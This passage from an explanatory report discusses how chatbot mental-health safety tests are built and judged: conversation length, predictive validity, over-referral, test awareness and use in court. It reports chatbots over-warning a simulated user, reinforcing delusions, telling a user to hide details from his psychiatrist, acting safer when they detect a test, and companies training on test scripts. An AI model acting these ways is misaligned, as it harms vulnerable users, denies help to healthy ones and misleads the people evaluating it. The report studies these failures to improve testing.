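Harm can also build up without any single alarming reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* gives compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as examples, and argues that researchers should grade the whole course of a conversation. They could report when a chatbot first endorsed a delusion, whether it later corrected itself and how long any warning lasted. Grading each reply separately can penalise good conversations too. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* notes that a filter might flag a helpful discussion because the user describes self-harm,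 yet pass a harmful one because no single reply crosses its threshold.

Tracking a conversation also shows where a company could intervene. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in each of several hundred conversations, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns, by about 0.4 points on average.

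Companies have started running longer tests. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. But 40 turns is still short compared with the use described in the King's College London reports, where the median was 12 months among people whose length of use was known.

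### Whether better scores mean fewer injuries

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a real outcome, here injury to users. None of the tests in the table measured predictive validity. Weilnhammer and colleagues say their scores estimate chatbot behaviour and are not clinical predictions about individual users.

Doctors have been badly misled by measures that stood in for the outcome they cared about. In the 1980s, they gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking a drug died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

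A chatbot's test score could be misleading. A company might train its model on published test scripts, so that the model handles a scripted case such as Lee's simulation theory well but an unscripted one such as Martin's energy theory badly. Fixing one problem could also worsen another. A warmer chatbot might be better at persuading a suicidal user to seek help, but also make lonely users more dependent. Some behaviours that testers count as risky may do little harm on average. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on emotional health when they randomly assigned people to relationship-seeking chatbots for a month.

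A little evidence suggests that poor test scores correlate with injuries. GPT-4o does badly in most of these tests, and most of the Vanderbilt cases of AI-associated psychosis came after its release, though Bergson and colleagues do not claim that the model caused them.

To test whether a chatbot's scores for harmful behaviour predict psychological illness in its users, a company could give a new version to a random half of consenting users first. An independent team would score the old and new versions beforehand on scenarios the company had never seen, and researchers would later compare the two groups' health records. If the new version scored much better but its users became ill just as often in a large enough study, the score would be a poor guide to that illness.

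The main obstacle is the number of participants needed to study an outcome as rare as psychosis, so researchers should start with depression and sleep. They would also have to repeat the study with several pairs of chatbot versions, because one pair cannot show that test scores predict injuries in general.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests a quicker first step. After a short conversation, researchers could ask people how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to keep talking. Later, they could ask how people slept. These are also stand-in measures, but they describe a person's state, which a transcript cannot reliably show.

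Comparing graded chat logs from people who became ill with those from people who stayed well would be much less informative. Delusional messages draw delusional replies, so the logs of those who became ill would look worse even if the replies had done no harm.

### Refusing too much and referring too soon

If every simulated user in a test is ill, a chatbot can get an excellent score by telling everyone to see a psychiatrist. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this in the 30-day test. From the third day, it treated the user's messages as signs of illness, and it advised him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. The early warning looks right in hindsight because the script was heading towards psychosis, but a healthy person who was stressed and short of sleep could have sent similar messages in the first few days.

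Such warnings could make users trust a chatbot less. Nadia, the teacher who enjoys debating whether her chatbot is conscious, might find them insulting and switch to a less careful product. A user in crisis might experience an abrupt refusal as abandonment. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares such a refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult, and cites research linking ending psychotherapy early with worse outcomes. That is a reason to study how chatbots end conversations, but it is not direct evidence that their refusals injure people.

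A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake of recognising that someone is ill but keeping them talking. Both versions of GPT-5.1 in the 30-day test eventually treated the user as unwell and offered plenty of reassurance, but neither advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 days and was also supportive, although the raters agreed poorly about how supportive each reply was.

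A chatbot can also refuse a request and still help. Lee asked for a letter telling his family that reality was a simulation. GPT-5.2 declined, but drafted a different letter saying that his thoughts had become overwhelming and that he did not want to cope alone. A rubric that only records refusals would not capture the value of that draft.

To detect over-correction, testers need to simulate healthy users, including people with unusual interests, novelists and people grieving in ordinary ways. They should report false alarms alongside missed cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues included healthy users, but used them to check that concerning replies were less common when the user was not vulnerable.

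### Models that recognise a test

A test overstates a chatbot's safety if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Nicholls and colleagues found a large difference in Gemini 3 Pro's responses before and after it was told about a test. It had gone along with Lee's delusions and told him to hide the details from his psychiatrist. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked for an assessment, it replied that it had "actively participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions".

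Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign in any conversation that a chatbot had recognised the test, and clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in the Weilnhammer study, said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the company's own automated test conversations.

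Real logs may reduce the problem, but preparing them can introduce new clues that the chat is a test. To protect privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced people's names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. A company can check for the problem by grading a sample of real conversations, with users' consent, using the test's rubric. If the model does much worse with real users who have similar symptoms, the test score is probably too favourable.

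### Test results in court

Test results can help a claimant show notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known about a danger. Internal results are the best evidence because they usually have a date and a list of recipients. A published study is weaker evidence unless the claimant can show that the company knew about it. *The Psychogenic Machine* appeared in September 2025, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew in April of that year. Its poor results for GPT-4o may still help to show that the model was flawed.

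If a company did not test for a harmful behaviour before release, a claimant can argue that a careful company would have done so. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

Tests can also show that a safer design was feasible. Nicholls and colleagues tested four models released between 18 November and 11 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores (0.26 and 0.12 out of 3), while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast had much higher ones (1.60 and 1.91). The makers of the riskier models can hardly argue that nobody knew how to build a safer model at the time. They could still argue that the safer models were worse in other ways, such as cost or false alarms, and a jury would have to weigh that argument.

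A company's own later model is harder to use as evidence against it. In American federal courts, Rule 407 prevents claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, though they can use them to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. California has a similar rule, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims. The claimants in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may therefore be able to use GPT-5.2's results to argue that GPT-4o's design was defective.

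Companies can use good test results as evidence of reasonable care. A claimant would then ask how long the test conversations were, whether the company tested the app or only the model, and whether it had trained the model on the test scenarios.

A general test adds little to an individual claimant's case when the claimant has a complete conversation log. Gareth does not need one to prove that the chatbot praised him for stopping lithium, because his log contains the reply. If he had lost the log, a test in which the same version praised 70 of 100 simulated patients for stopping their medication would make his account more believable. He would still need his psychiatrist's evidence to show that the praise made him more ill.
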